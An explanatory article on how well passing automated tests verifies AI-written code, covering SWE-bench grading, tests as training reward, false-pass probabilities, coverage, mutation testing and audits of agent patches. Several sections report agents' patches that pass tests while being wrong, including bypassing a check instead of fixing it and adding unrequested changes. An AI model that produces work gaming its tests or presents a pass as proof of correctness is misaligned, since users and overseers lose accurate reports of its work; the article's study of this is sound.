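# What passing automated tests shows, and does not show, about AI-written work

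## What a passing test suite is and why it matters for delegating work to AI

An automated test is a short program that runs another program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A set of these tests is called a test suite. Developers run the suite each time they change the code and learn, often within seconds, which tests passed and which failed. Few other kinds of skilled work have a check like this, so writers on AI often cite software as a domain where machine-made work is easy to check. If they are right, programming is also among the safer jobs to hand to an AI agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps with little supervision. How far they are right depends on what passing the tests shows about the code.

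### One function and three tests

Suppose a shop's website needs a function that takes a percentage off a price. In the programming language Python, the function and a small suite for it might look like this:

```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    return price - price * percent / 100

def test_ordinary_discount():
    assert discounted(200, 10) == 180

def test_no_discount():
    assert discounted(50, 0) == 50

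def test_full_discount():
    assert discounted(80, 100) == 0
```

Each test calls the function with particular numbers. The line that begins with `assert` is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. Whoever wrote the tests calculated the expected values 180, 50 and 0. Researchers call the source of the expected result the test oracle. Here the oracle is a person's arithmetic, written into the assertions; elsewhere it might be an older program that people trust, or somebody looking at a screen. The assertions are the suite's only information about what the shop wants.

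Suppose that months later a developer adds an extra five per cent off for members but mistakenly gives it to everybody. The first test, which passed before the change, now fails. Developers call this kind of breakage a regression, and a test that guards against it a regression test. Any test that passed before a change and should still pass after it can serve as one.

A test suite can be wrong in two ways. In a false pass, a wrong or otherwise unacceptable solution passes the tests. In a false rejection, an acceptable solution fails them, for example because a test requires an exact error message and the programmer used different wording that works just as well.

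### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The best-known use of test suites to judge AI work is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each of its 2,294 tasks starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a human developer had already dealt with. The developer had normally changed the program and added or altered some tests. The researchers used the program change as the reference patch (a patch is a file that lists which lines to add and which to remove) and the tests to grade the AI's work. They ran the tests with and without the human fix, and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing. About one in forty of the roughly 93,000 contributions they collected passed all the filters.

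The model gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It does not get the tests, which is why people call them hidden tests. After the model submits its patch, the grading software restores the old codebase, installs it, adds the human developer's tests, applies the model's patch and runs the test files. It then goes through two lists:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They stand for the thing the issue asked for.
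- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after. They are regression tests, and stand for everything the patch should have left alone.

The model solves the task only if every test on both lists passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure, and a patch that the software cannot apply scores zero. There is no partial credit, and no human reads the patch.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test checks that the same call now returns the expression 2x/(x−1). The reviewer OpenAI engaged to screen the task reasonably thought the test was fair and would admit any valid solution, but it covers only the input that the user had reported.

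That is not an unusual proportion. In the median task, Jimenez and colleagues count a single fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The averages are higher, because a few tasks have huge suites, but in a typical task most of the checking concerns what already worked, and the verdict on the new behaviour rests on one test. (A single test can contain several assertions, so the count understates the checking somewhat.)

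SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, made up of 500 tasks that professional developers kept after screening. For some time it was the standard measure of coding ability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because some of the tests were faulty and partly because models had seen the solutions in training. Automated tests are still used to grade AI-written code.

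### Three uses of one verdict

The same pass-or-fail result has three uses. The first is as a benchmark score, which is the share of tasks a model solves. The best model in the 2023 paper scored 1.96% on the full SWE-bench, and the best model by February 2026 scored 80.9% on the Verified subset. The second is as a reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task many times and an automatic score is used to make the behaviour behind the better attempts more likely. *SWE-Master* (2026), a project to train coding agents, uses SWE-bench's rule unchanged, under which a patch earns 1 if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass, and 0 otherwise. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "standard recipe" for such agents and writes it as a product, R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ, where each o is 1 if that test passes and 0 if it fails, so one failure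 among a hundred tests reduces the reward to 0.

Finally, a pass serves as a signal that the work is done. In its guide to Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic advises users to supply a check the agent can run, which it says is the difference between "a session you watch and one you walk away from". The agent works, runs the check, reads the result and keeps going until the check passes. When Anthropic studied how people fare with the tool, it accepted passing tests, or work the user had committed to the project, as evidence that a session had succeeded. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a setting that adds a change to a project as soon as the required reviews and status checks pass. Status checks usually include the test suite, so if a project requires no human review, the suite may be the only check on an agent's patch before it reaches the product.

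All three uses rely on the same test result, so they are all affected when that result is wrong. An incorrect patch that passes the tests raises a benchmark score, and it would earn full reward in training.

### The verification-cost account

Why should a cheap verdict matter so much? The usual answer is an informal theory about which work AI will take over first, and its best-known statement comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to verify. For other tasks the two are about equal (adding a pair of 900-digit numbers), and for some the order flips: anyone can propose a novel diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to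 verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will in the end solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks "easy to verify" down into five conditions:

1. *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. *Fast to verify*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. *Scalable to verify*: many checks can run at the same time.
4. *Low noise*: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
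5. *Continuous reward*: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

A test suite meets the conditions on speed and scale. It does less well on continuous reward, since a patch either passes or fails, but Wei points out that most benchmarks share this defect and that averaging over many tasks compensates for it. The low-noise condition concerns how reliably the verdict reflects what it stands for, and speed can't make up for a lack of that reliability. Tossing a coin for each patch would be fast and easy to scale, but the result would be unrelated to the quality of the patch.

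Wei grants that reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but says that given test cases "with ample coverage" anyone can check a solution quickly. Someone has to prepare the tests first, but each later check then takes little effort. This depends heavily on the coverage being ample. His other software example seems weaker. He says that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, yet any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but can't tell by looking whether the site stores passwords safely.

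Andrej Karpathy reaches much the same view of AI capability in his essay *Verifiability*. He argues that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Programming meets these conditions because a computer can restore a codebase to its starting state, run thousands of copies side by side, and score each with the tests. Where there is no such check, as in much creative or strategic work, training has to rely on imitation or on the hope that skill learned elsewhere carries over. We should therefore expect AI's abilities to be uneven, and much stronger on tasks it can practise.

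Delegating work saves more time when the result is quick to check. Suppose a repair would take an engineer four hours. If she needs three hours to satisfy herself that an agent's patch is good, handing over the job saves her one hour; if she needs a minute, it saves nearly all four. Bad attempts also take little of her time, because the agent can try again before she looks. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a study of how people hand work to coding agents, draws on research into human-AI teams to argue that an AI teammate's value depends on the effort needed to verify its work as well as on its raw capability. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose that a system should delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If a piece of work is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system should keep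 dividing it until each part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated unit test (a test of one small part of a program, like the three above). Work that nobody can check easily then needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision.

Events so far fit the account fairly well. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* says progress since January 2025 has been greatest on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify. On delegation, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that software engineering makes up nearly half of all agent actions through its public interface. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) observe in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that early adoption clustered where people could verify outputs in seconds. None of this isolates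 the cause, because the people who build agents are programmers, who naturally tried them first on programming, and there is a huge amount of public code to train on. Ease of checking probably explains a good part of the pattern, but these figures can't show how much.

### Which verification the account needs

The argument so far depends on verification cost, which is the time and money needed to establish that a piece of work is good enough to use, and not on tests in particular. Running a test suite certainly takes little of either. But the engineer in the example saves her four hours only if the one-minute check gives her the same information as three hours of reading would have, which is the low-noise condition again.

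There are reasons to doubt that passing tests shows a program is correct, even before looking at any data. Tomašev and colleagues list formal proofs and unit tests side by side, but a proof can cover every input that a specification (a written statement of what the program must do) allows, while the tests of the discount function cover three. The tests in SWE-bench came from people who had already solved the problem, but someone who asks an agent for a new feature must write the tests or have the agent write them. Anthropic suggests having one session of Claude write the tests and another write the code to pass them. In the same guide, it recommends that a separate reviewer check the changes before the user considers the work done, and more strongly the longer the agent has worked alone. Evidently Anthropic does not regard passing tests as complete verification either.

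Much of the confusion comes from letting one word, "passes", stand for three different claims. The discount function is enough to tell them apart.

*These tests passed.* This is close to a plain fact. The function returned 180, 50 and 0 when it should have. Researchers in automatic program repair use the term "plausible patch" to mean only that a patch passes the tests.

*The behaviour is right.* This is a claim about every input the function will meet. If a clerk types 150 into the percentage box, the function prices an 80-dollar item at minus 40 dollars, and no test covers that input. The shop may never have written down that prices cannot fall below zero, but it was part of the intent, meaning what the owner wanted, stated or not. In its 2024 description of SWE-bench, OpenAI says that if the fail-to-pass tests pass, the edit solves the issue. That is a reasonable scoring rule, but as a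 statement about the software it is an inference, and only as good as the tests. By 2026, OpenAI was describing tests that fully verify correct functionality as an ideal that is difficult to reach.

*The work is fit to use.* A program can behave as asked and still be unacceptable. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of how researchers score AI systems that write code, mentions programs that meet their functional requirements but expose security flaws, and others that behave correctly but are inefficient or hard to understand. An agent might connect the discount function to the website so that the customer's browser supplies the percentage. Every price would be calculated correctly, but any customer with a little technical knowledge could choose his own discount. Or the agent might paste the formula into six pages, each of which works, so the next developer would have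 to find all six when the rule changes. Correct behaviour may be enough for a benchmark of coding ability, but a shopkeeper who lets the patch go live also needs it to be secure, efficient and easy to maintain.

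## How much a pass should raise confidence

Concluding that a program behaves correctly because it passed its tests is an inference, and basic probability theory shows how strong it is. A test suite detects wrong programs much as a medical test detects a disease. It can err by passing a wrong program (a false pass) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). "Correct" here refers only to behaviour, not to security or ease of maintenance.

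### The chance that a passing patch is wrong

Let p be the share of submitted patches that are correct, s the chance that a correct patch passes the suite, and f the chance that a wrong patch passes it. A patch may pass because it is correct and the suite accepts it, which has probability ps, or because it is wrong and the suite misses the mistake, which has probability (1 − p)f. Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives the chance that a passing patch is correct:

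P(correct | pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an agent gets 60% of its patches right, and the suite accepts 95% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 patches, 600 are correct and 570 of those pass, while 400 are wrong and 120 of those pass. That makes 690 passes, of which 120, or about 17%, are wrong. The suite has done useful work, since 40% of the patches were wrong to begin with, but a team that merges whatever passes still merges a wrong patch about one time in six. (This assumes one attempt per task. An agent that keeps trying until something passes gets more wrong patches through.)

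Suppose a better agent is right 90% of the time. If the same suite tests 1,000 of its patches, 855 correct ones and 30 wrong ones pass, so only about 3% of passes are wrong. A pass is more trustworthy when the model is better, as long as f stays the same.

The value of f may change, because it depends on the mistakes as well as on the suite. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 73,785 faulty programs written by language models and found that almost any test would expose 43,272 of them. If a better model mainly stops making crude mistakes like these, its remaining mistakes are the ones that tests tend to miss. In the extreme case, the new agent fixes only the 280 wrong patches that the suite was already catching. It is then right 88% of the time, but all 120 of its wrong patches pass, and about 13% of passes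 are wrong. If f had stayed at 0.3, 4% of passes would have been wrong.

The pass rate doesn't reveal f either. With s at 0.95, three quite different situations produce the same rate:

| Agent's share of correct patches (p) | Chance that a wrong patch passes (f) | Pass rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.05 | 69% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 69% | 17% |
| 0.42 | 0.50 | 69% | 42% |

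Someone who sees only the 69% can't tell whether it came from a good agent and a strict suite or a poor agent and a lax one. To find out, they have to check a sample of the passing patches another way, or run the suite on programs they know are wrong.

In terms of odds, a pass multiplies the odds that the patch is correct by s/f. In the first example that ratio is about 3.2, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 4.75. If f equals s, a pass carries no information, and if f is larger than s, a pass lowers confidence. This can happen when a model also writes the tests, because the tests themselves may be wrong. *CVeDRL* (2026), which presents a method for training code verifiers, derives the condition under which a pass raises confidence. Suppose a generated test checks for the right answer with probability a, and reaches the faulty part of a wrong program with probability r. A correct program passes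 with probability a. A wrong program fails only if the test both reaches the fault and checks for the right answer, so it passes with probability 1 − ar. A pass therefore raises confidence only if a is greater than 1 − ar, which means a must be greater than 1/(1 + r). If r is 0.8, more than about 56% of the tests must check for the right answer before a pass raises confidence.

### How much a clean run rules out

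Part of f comes from the small number of inputs that a suite tests. If a program fails on a fraction q of the inputs it receives in real use, it will pass n tests drawn at random from that use with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A program that fails on one input in a hundred passes 50 such tests about 60% of the time, so its f is about 0.6.

The same expression gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. If (1 − q)ⁿ is below 0.05, a program with failure rate q would fail at least one of the n tests more than 95% of the time, so it is reasonable to conclude that the true rate is lower than q. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − q is about −q when q is small, this bound is about 3/n. Three hundred random tests without a failure therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 100. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, and even then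 a shop with a million orders a day could get a hundred of them wrong. The approximation is too rough for only three tests, as in the discount suite, where the exact bound is 63%.

Even a suite of 30,000 tests would not normally justify that bound, because its inputs are not random draws from real use. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers write tests to exercise a new feature, expose a particular defect or reach some target. If whoever wrote the code also chose the inputs, the suite probably lacks the cases they overlooked in the code. Running the suite every night does not help either, because it uses the same inputs each time.

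A test suite with deliberately chosen inputs can catch far more bugs than a random suite of the same size. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a book on concurrent programming, gives the example of a bug that appears in 1% of runs. It takes 458 runs to have a 99% chance of seeing it, but only 13 if a targeted test makes it appear 30% of the time. This advantage applies only to the kinds of bug the tests target, and the results can't be used to estimate an overall failure rate.

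Even ideal random testing would take too long to show that software is reliable enough for lives to depend on it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. They also extrapolated from the debugging history of a real program, whose failure rate per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

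Most of the code that people give to agents doesn't need to be nearly this reliable. Testing also takes much less time for a system that handles few inputs. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to test each, would take 16 days to test. Still, Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

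### The oracle problem

Each of those 30,000 tests also needs a correct answer to check the program's output against. A computer can easily generate inputs, but the difficulty of determining the correct output for each one is called the test oracle problem, and for some programs it is severe. Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that people often write a program because they don't know the answer, and she called programs "non-testable" when nobody can practically determine what the output should be.

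*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) reviews 694 publications on how to tell whether a program has behaved correctly, and sorts the methods. A formal specification can supply the expected result. Without one, testers can derive it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Some behaviour, such as a crash, is wrong in almost any program, so a tool can look for it without a description of what the program should do. When none of these methods is enough, a person has to judge, using expectations that may not be written down.

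Barr and colleagues call a test oracle sound if it accepts only correct behavior, and complete if it accepts all correct behavior. An unsound oracle raises f, the chance that faulty work passes, and an incomplete one lowers s, the chance that correct work passes. Even a sound oracle would leave f above zero, because it judges behavior only on the inputs that somebody tries.

Comparing a program's outputs with those of a second, separately written program can miss errors, because different authors may make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

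Language models are particularly prone to writing tests that preserve a bug. A model that is shown the discount function from earlier and asked to test a 150% discount may well write `assert discounted(80, 150) == -40`. This assertion matches what the code does instead of what the shop wants, so it passes now but will fail if a developer later stops prices falling below zero. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, warn that assertions copied from a buggy program can lock in the behaviour that needs to change.

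To measure how much this matters, Hamidi and colleagues set aside the crude faults and kept the hardest one for each task, which left 6,066 faulty programs. They counted a fault as triggered if some test input made the program's output differ from a reference program's, and as detected if the test's assertion also flagged the difference. The model-written suites triggered roughly a third of the faults but detected only 1–2%. Most of the triggered faults went undetected because the test's expected answer was not good enough. Hiding the code and having models write assertions from the task description improved detection by only about 6.6% on average. Because the researchers chose the hardest faults, the 1–2% figure is not a detection rate for everyday mistakes. The gap between triggering and detecting is more informative, and adding more inputs would not close it.

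### Coverage and planted faults

Teams rarely know f, so they use measures of how thorough a suite looks. The most common is coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Suppose the shop charges 5 dollars for delivery, and nothing on orders of 50 dollars or more:

```python
def delivery(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_large_order():
    assert delivery(80) == 0

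def test_small_order():
    assert delivery(20) == 5
```

The two tests run every line and take the `if` both ways, so statement coverage and branch coverage are both 100%. But a customer whose order is exactly 50 dollars still pays for delivery, because the programmer typed `>` where the rule needs `>=`. Coverage would stay at 100% even without the assertions, although the tests could then catch only crashes.

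Mutation testing is a more direct way to get at f. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small planted fault, and runs the suite on them. Each copy is a mutant. If a test fails on it, the suite has killed the mutant, and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score. Five mutants of the delivery function might fare like this:

| Planted change | Result |
|---|---|
| `total > 50` becomes `total < 50` | killed |
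| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | killed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | killed |
| `total > 50` becomes `total > 51` | survives |
| `total > 50` becomes `total >= 50` | survives |

The mutation score is 60%. If real mistakes resembled the planted ones, a wrong program would pass this suite about 40% of the time, so 1 minus the mutation score is a rough estimate of f. The last surviving mutant happens to be the program the shop wanted. To write a test that catches it, a developer has to find out what the shop charges for an order of exactly 50 dollars, which exposes the bug in the original program.

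*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) applies this method to agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents' own tests killed 68.1% of 1,962 mutants, which would put f at about 0.32, close to the figure in the worked example. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents write whole test suites from a specification, and their tests often cover a program's core functions but leave out edge cases and combinations of inputs. One planted fault showed up only when the program received two files. One model's suite included a test with two files, while another's used a single file throughout and missed the fault.

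Researchers have long disputed how well coverage predicts whether a test suite will catch faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) made 31,000 suites by picking tests at random from those of five large Java programs, then compared each suite's coverage with the number of mutants it killed. Suites with more coverage generally killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and for the date library Joda Time it fell from above 0.8 to practically zero. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness little better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised developers to use coverage to find neglected code, not as a target.

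*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, gave contrary evidence. It compared the existing suites of many projects, which is closer to a developer's situation, and found that statement coverage was the best predictor of mutants killed. Gopinath, from that study, and Holmes later coauthored a 2020 paper with Chen and others, which argues that holding suite size fixed is misleading. Developers write tests to check something, not to reach a set number, and coverage and the number of tests grow together, so fixing one hides much of the effect of the other. Chen and colleagues also made a fairer comparison on 231 real bugs, choosing tests because they added coverage, because they killed more mutants, or at random. Both methods beat random choice at equal size. Coverage did at least as well as mutants until there was no more code to cover, after which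 mutants still helped identify useful tests.

Raising coverage is therefore worthwhile. The stronger reading of the 2014 result, that coverage hardly matters once suite size is accounted for, looks wrong. But none of these studies shows how to estimate f from a coverage figure. Two suites can both have 100% coverage while one lets through far more wrong programs than the other.

Mutation score comes closer but also has problems. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Inozemtseva and Holmes counted every mutant that a project's full suite missed as one of these, up to 35% of the total, though the suites probably missed some because the tests had real gaps. The planted faults may also be the wrong kind. There is good evidence that they track human programmers' mistakes, but Hamidi and colleagues found that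 they did not track those of language models. Suites chosen to kill mutants triggered 32.2% of the hard faults, while suites chosen for statement coverage triggered 32.9%. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes one response, a system at Meta that plants faults of specific classes and then generates tests to catch them.

The larger difficulty is that mutation testing treats the current program as correct. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 language models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each in a buggy and a repaired version. When the models worked from the repaired code, coverage and mutation score were useful for judging which model's tests would catch later bugs. When they worked from the buggy code, coverage did not reliably show whether the tests would find the existing bug. Mutation testing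 was impossible there, because it requires a suite that passes on the original program, which excludes the tests that expose the bug. The same problem arises whenever an agent writes a faulty feature and its tests in the same session.

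## Wrong behaviour on inputs the tests never try

Even when every expected answer in a test suite is right, a patch can pass the suite and still fail on other inputs. One SWE-bench task concerns seaborn, a Python library for drawing statistical charts. Its `PolyFit` class fits a curve to a set of points, but could not handle points with a missing x or y value. The natural fix is to leave out every point that lacks either value. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, describe a patch from an IBM agent that removed the missing values from each column separately. In simplified form:

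```python
y = data["y"].dropna()
x = data["x"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("different numbers of x and y values")
```

The developer's test blanks out x and y in the same rows. Both columns then lose the same entries, so the remaining values still pair up correctly and the patch passes. Other patterns of missing data give different results:

| Missing values | After the patch removes them | Result |
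|---|---|---|
| x and y in row 3 (the tested pattern) | The columns still match | Correct curve |
| x in row 3 | x is one value shorter than y | Error |
| x in row 3, y in row 5 | Equal lengths, but the x from row 4 pairs with the y from row 3 | Wrong curve, no error |

When Yu and colleagues added a test with values missing only from x, the patch stopped with its own error message. The pattern in the last row would do more harm, because the user would get a wrong curve with no warning. The original test was probably adequate for the developer, who knew how the real fix worked and only had to confirm it. But it was a poor way to grade someone else's patch, which could go wrong in ways the developer had no reason to consider.

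### Automated program repair

The first measurements of this problem come from automated program repair, which builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer. GenProg, an influential early tool, contained no language model. It repeatedly deleted code from a program or copied in code from elsewhere in the same program, and ran the tests on each result, until a version passed or time ran out. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

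In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the 414 patches behind that figure. Only 110 produced the right output on their own tests. Faulty test scripts had let the others through. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that it produced the right image. Of the 110 patches that really passed their tests, 5 were correct.

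Of the 110 patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting some code or leaving a function early. Typically only one test used the buggy feature, so GenProg could pass by disabling it. In libtiff, GenProg's patches removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened a security hole from an earlier version. Qi and colleagues built a tool, Kali, that can only remove functionality, and it found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg. They also reran GenProg on the bugs it had got wrong, with repaired scripts and additional tests. It produced one more round of wrong patches. Once they added tests to catch those, it produced no patches at all, so the better tests removed the false passes but did not help GenProg find correct fixes.

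In the same year Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, gave repair tools one test suite and graded the results with another. They used 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had written for an introductory course. The course instructor wrote one suite from the assignment, and the researchers generated the other with a tool so that it ran every branch of the model solution. GenProg was given the instructor's tests and kept only patches that passed all of them, but its median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests. Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, the machine-learning term for a model that fits its training data and does worse on new data. Suites with higher coverage led to better patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to break something than to fix it.

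The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves, and their fixes also failed some tests in the other suite. By this measure the tools did no worse than the students. The result shows that people who rely on an incomplete test suite can also write faulty programs that pass it. It doesn't show how often professionals overfit, because these students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines.

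GenProg's error rate has little bearing on today's agents, which read the bug report and write a fix meant to address it. On SWE-bench they can't see the hidden tests, so they can't search for a patch that merely passes them. But an agent that revises its work until its own tests pass is doing something closer to what GenProg did. Wu and colleagues discuss an experiment on 449 tasks in which models revised their patches against generated tests. Revision helped, but by much less than the results on those tests would suggest. Before revision, 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the generated tests, and 50 of those failed the hidden ones. After revision, 251 passed, and 64 of those failed. The net gain was 22 passes on the generated tests, but only eight more patches passed both sets. With GPT-4o the net gain was again 22, and nine more patches passed both.

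### Comparing AI patches with the human fix

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developer changed along with the fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, first ran the rest of each project's tests on all 877 plausible patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passes. One changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an older format, and Django's existing function for that format failed to decode the result. The project already had a test for this, in a file that SWE-bench doesn't run. A team that runs its whole suite before merging would catch such mistakes, so these 68 patches show a weakness in the benchmark more than in testing in general.

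To find what the developers' tests miss, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which two patches behave differently. It works in three steps:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the changed code.
2. For up to ten of these functions, it shows a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
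3. It runs each such test 20 times with each patch, and discards tests whose results are unstable.

PatchDiff found a difference between the agent's patch and the reference patch in 260 of the 877 cases (29.6%). The wider developer tests had missed 215 of these. But a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong, so the researchers judged a sample of 77 by hand against the issue, the code and the test results. They classed 22 as incorrect and 4 as correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

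One of the clear errors was in SymPy. Users who created a point with automatic evaluation switched off got an error about imaginary coordinates, even for the point (1, 2). The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The point (1, 2) then worked, but so did points with the imaginary number i as a coordinate, which SymPy should reject. The agent had bypassed the faulty check instead of repairing it, much as GenProg did in libtiff. Half of the 22 incorrect patches similarly did what the issue asked but broke something else. Another six fixed the problem for only some of the inputs the issue covered.

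In one undecided case, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures with Python's standard `pickle` module. The agent's patch lets the figure save, but when it is loaded again, one of its parts is missing its link to the drawing canvas, which the reference patch preserves. The issue never mentions the link, so nobody can tell from it whether the agent's version is acceptable.

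In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from an extra change the agent had made, and in only 4 from something it had left out. Extra changes also accounted for 8 of the 22 definite errors. Changes that the issue did not call for therefore deserve particular attention from anyone reviewing an agent's patch.

If the sample is representative, about 11% of the 877 patches were incorrect, counting all the undecided ones as acceptable. Counting them all as wrong would raise the figure to about 31%. A patch with no known difference could still be wrong, especially as PatchDiff used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, to write its tests.

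### Adding the missing tests

Hand inspection has to be repeated for every new patch, but a test added to the benchmark can catch the same mistake in later ones. UTBoost, the project behind the seaborn example, set out to add such tests. It used GPT-4o to write them for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Whenever an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, 26 of them in Verified. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for those 26 tasks, and 92 of these patches failed the new tests.

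Some false passes came from errors in SWE-bench's grading software rather than gaps in the tests. The software reads test results from a text log, and it could misread them when a test's name and result were on separate lines. In one Django task, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. After Yu and colleagues fixed the log reader, the lists of required tests changed in more than half of the tasks. The fix alone exposed 64 patches that had wrongly passed in Lite and 79 in Verified. Together, the new tests and the fix overturned 345 passes, after which the two agents leading Verified at the end of 2024 were tied.

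The same first author later led a much harsher audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified and strengthened the tests in two stages. First, GPT-5 writes extra tests for each task, loosens those that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, and adds tests for lines that the change affects but no test has yet run. The second stage is a form of mutation testing in which the model chooses the faults. It writes subtly faulty patches that pass the original tests, then writes tests to reject any that the strengthened tests still accept. For example, one task concerns data files in which the word "NO", in any mix of capitals, marks a missing value. The model wrote a patch that recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the existing tests accepted it.

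The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or about one in five. One rejected patch concerned a button in Django's administration pages that saves a copy of a record. The button should appear for anyone with permission to add records. The agent's patch also required permission to change existing ones, so it hid the button from users who could add records but not change them. None of the original tests covered such a user. When the researchers inspected 100 rejected patches, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Simple slips, such as a mishandled boundary or data type, were much rarer.

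The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth, while an agent from the company Sonar rose from eighth to second. All 30 agents changed position. The original scores lay within nine points of one another and the losses ranged from about 11 to 18 points, so the order depended heavily on which mistakes the tests happened to catch. The tests were no better on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent had solved under half of all the tasks. Scores on 150 of its tasks fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on Verified.

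Stronger tests can also be too strict. The researchers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details peculiar to the reference patch, and they revised those tests before counting. If those tasks are excluded, 1,683 rejections remain, about 15% of the patches. This figure is more cautious, but it still depends on the judgment that the tests for the other tasks are fair.

### Why the audits disagree

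Yu and colleagues also ran UTBoost's tests on the same 11,041 patches, and those tests rejected only 105. The rejection rate for the same patches was therefore 1% or 20%, depending on the tests used. An audit finds only the errors its tests can detect, so a low rate may mean that the patches are good or that the audit is weak.

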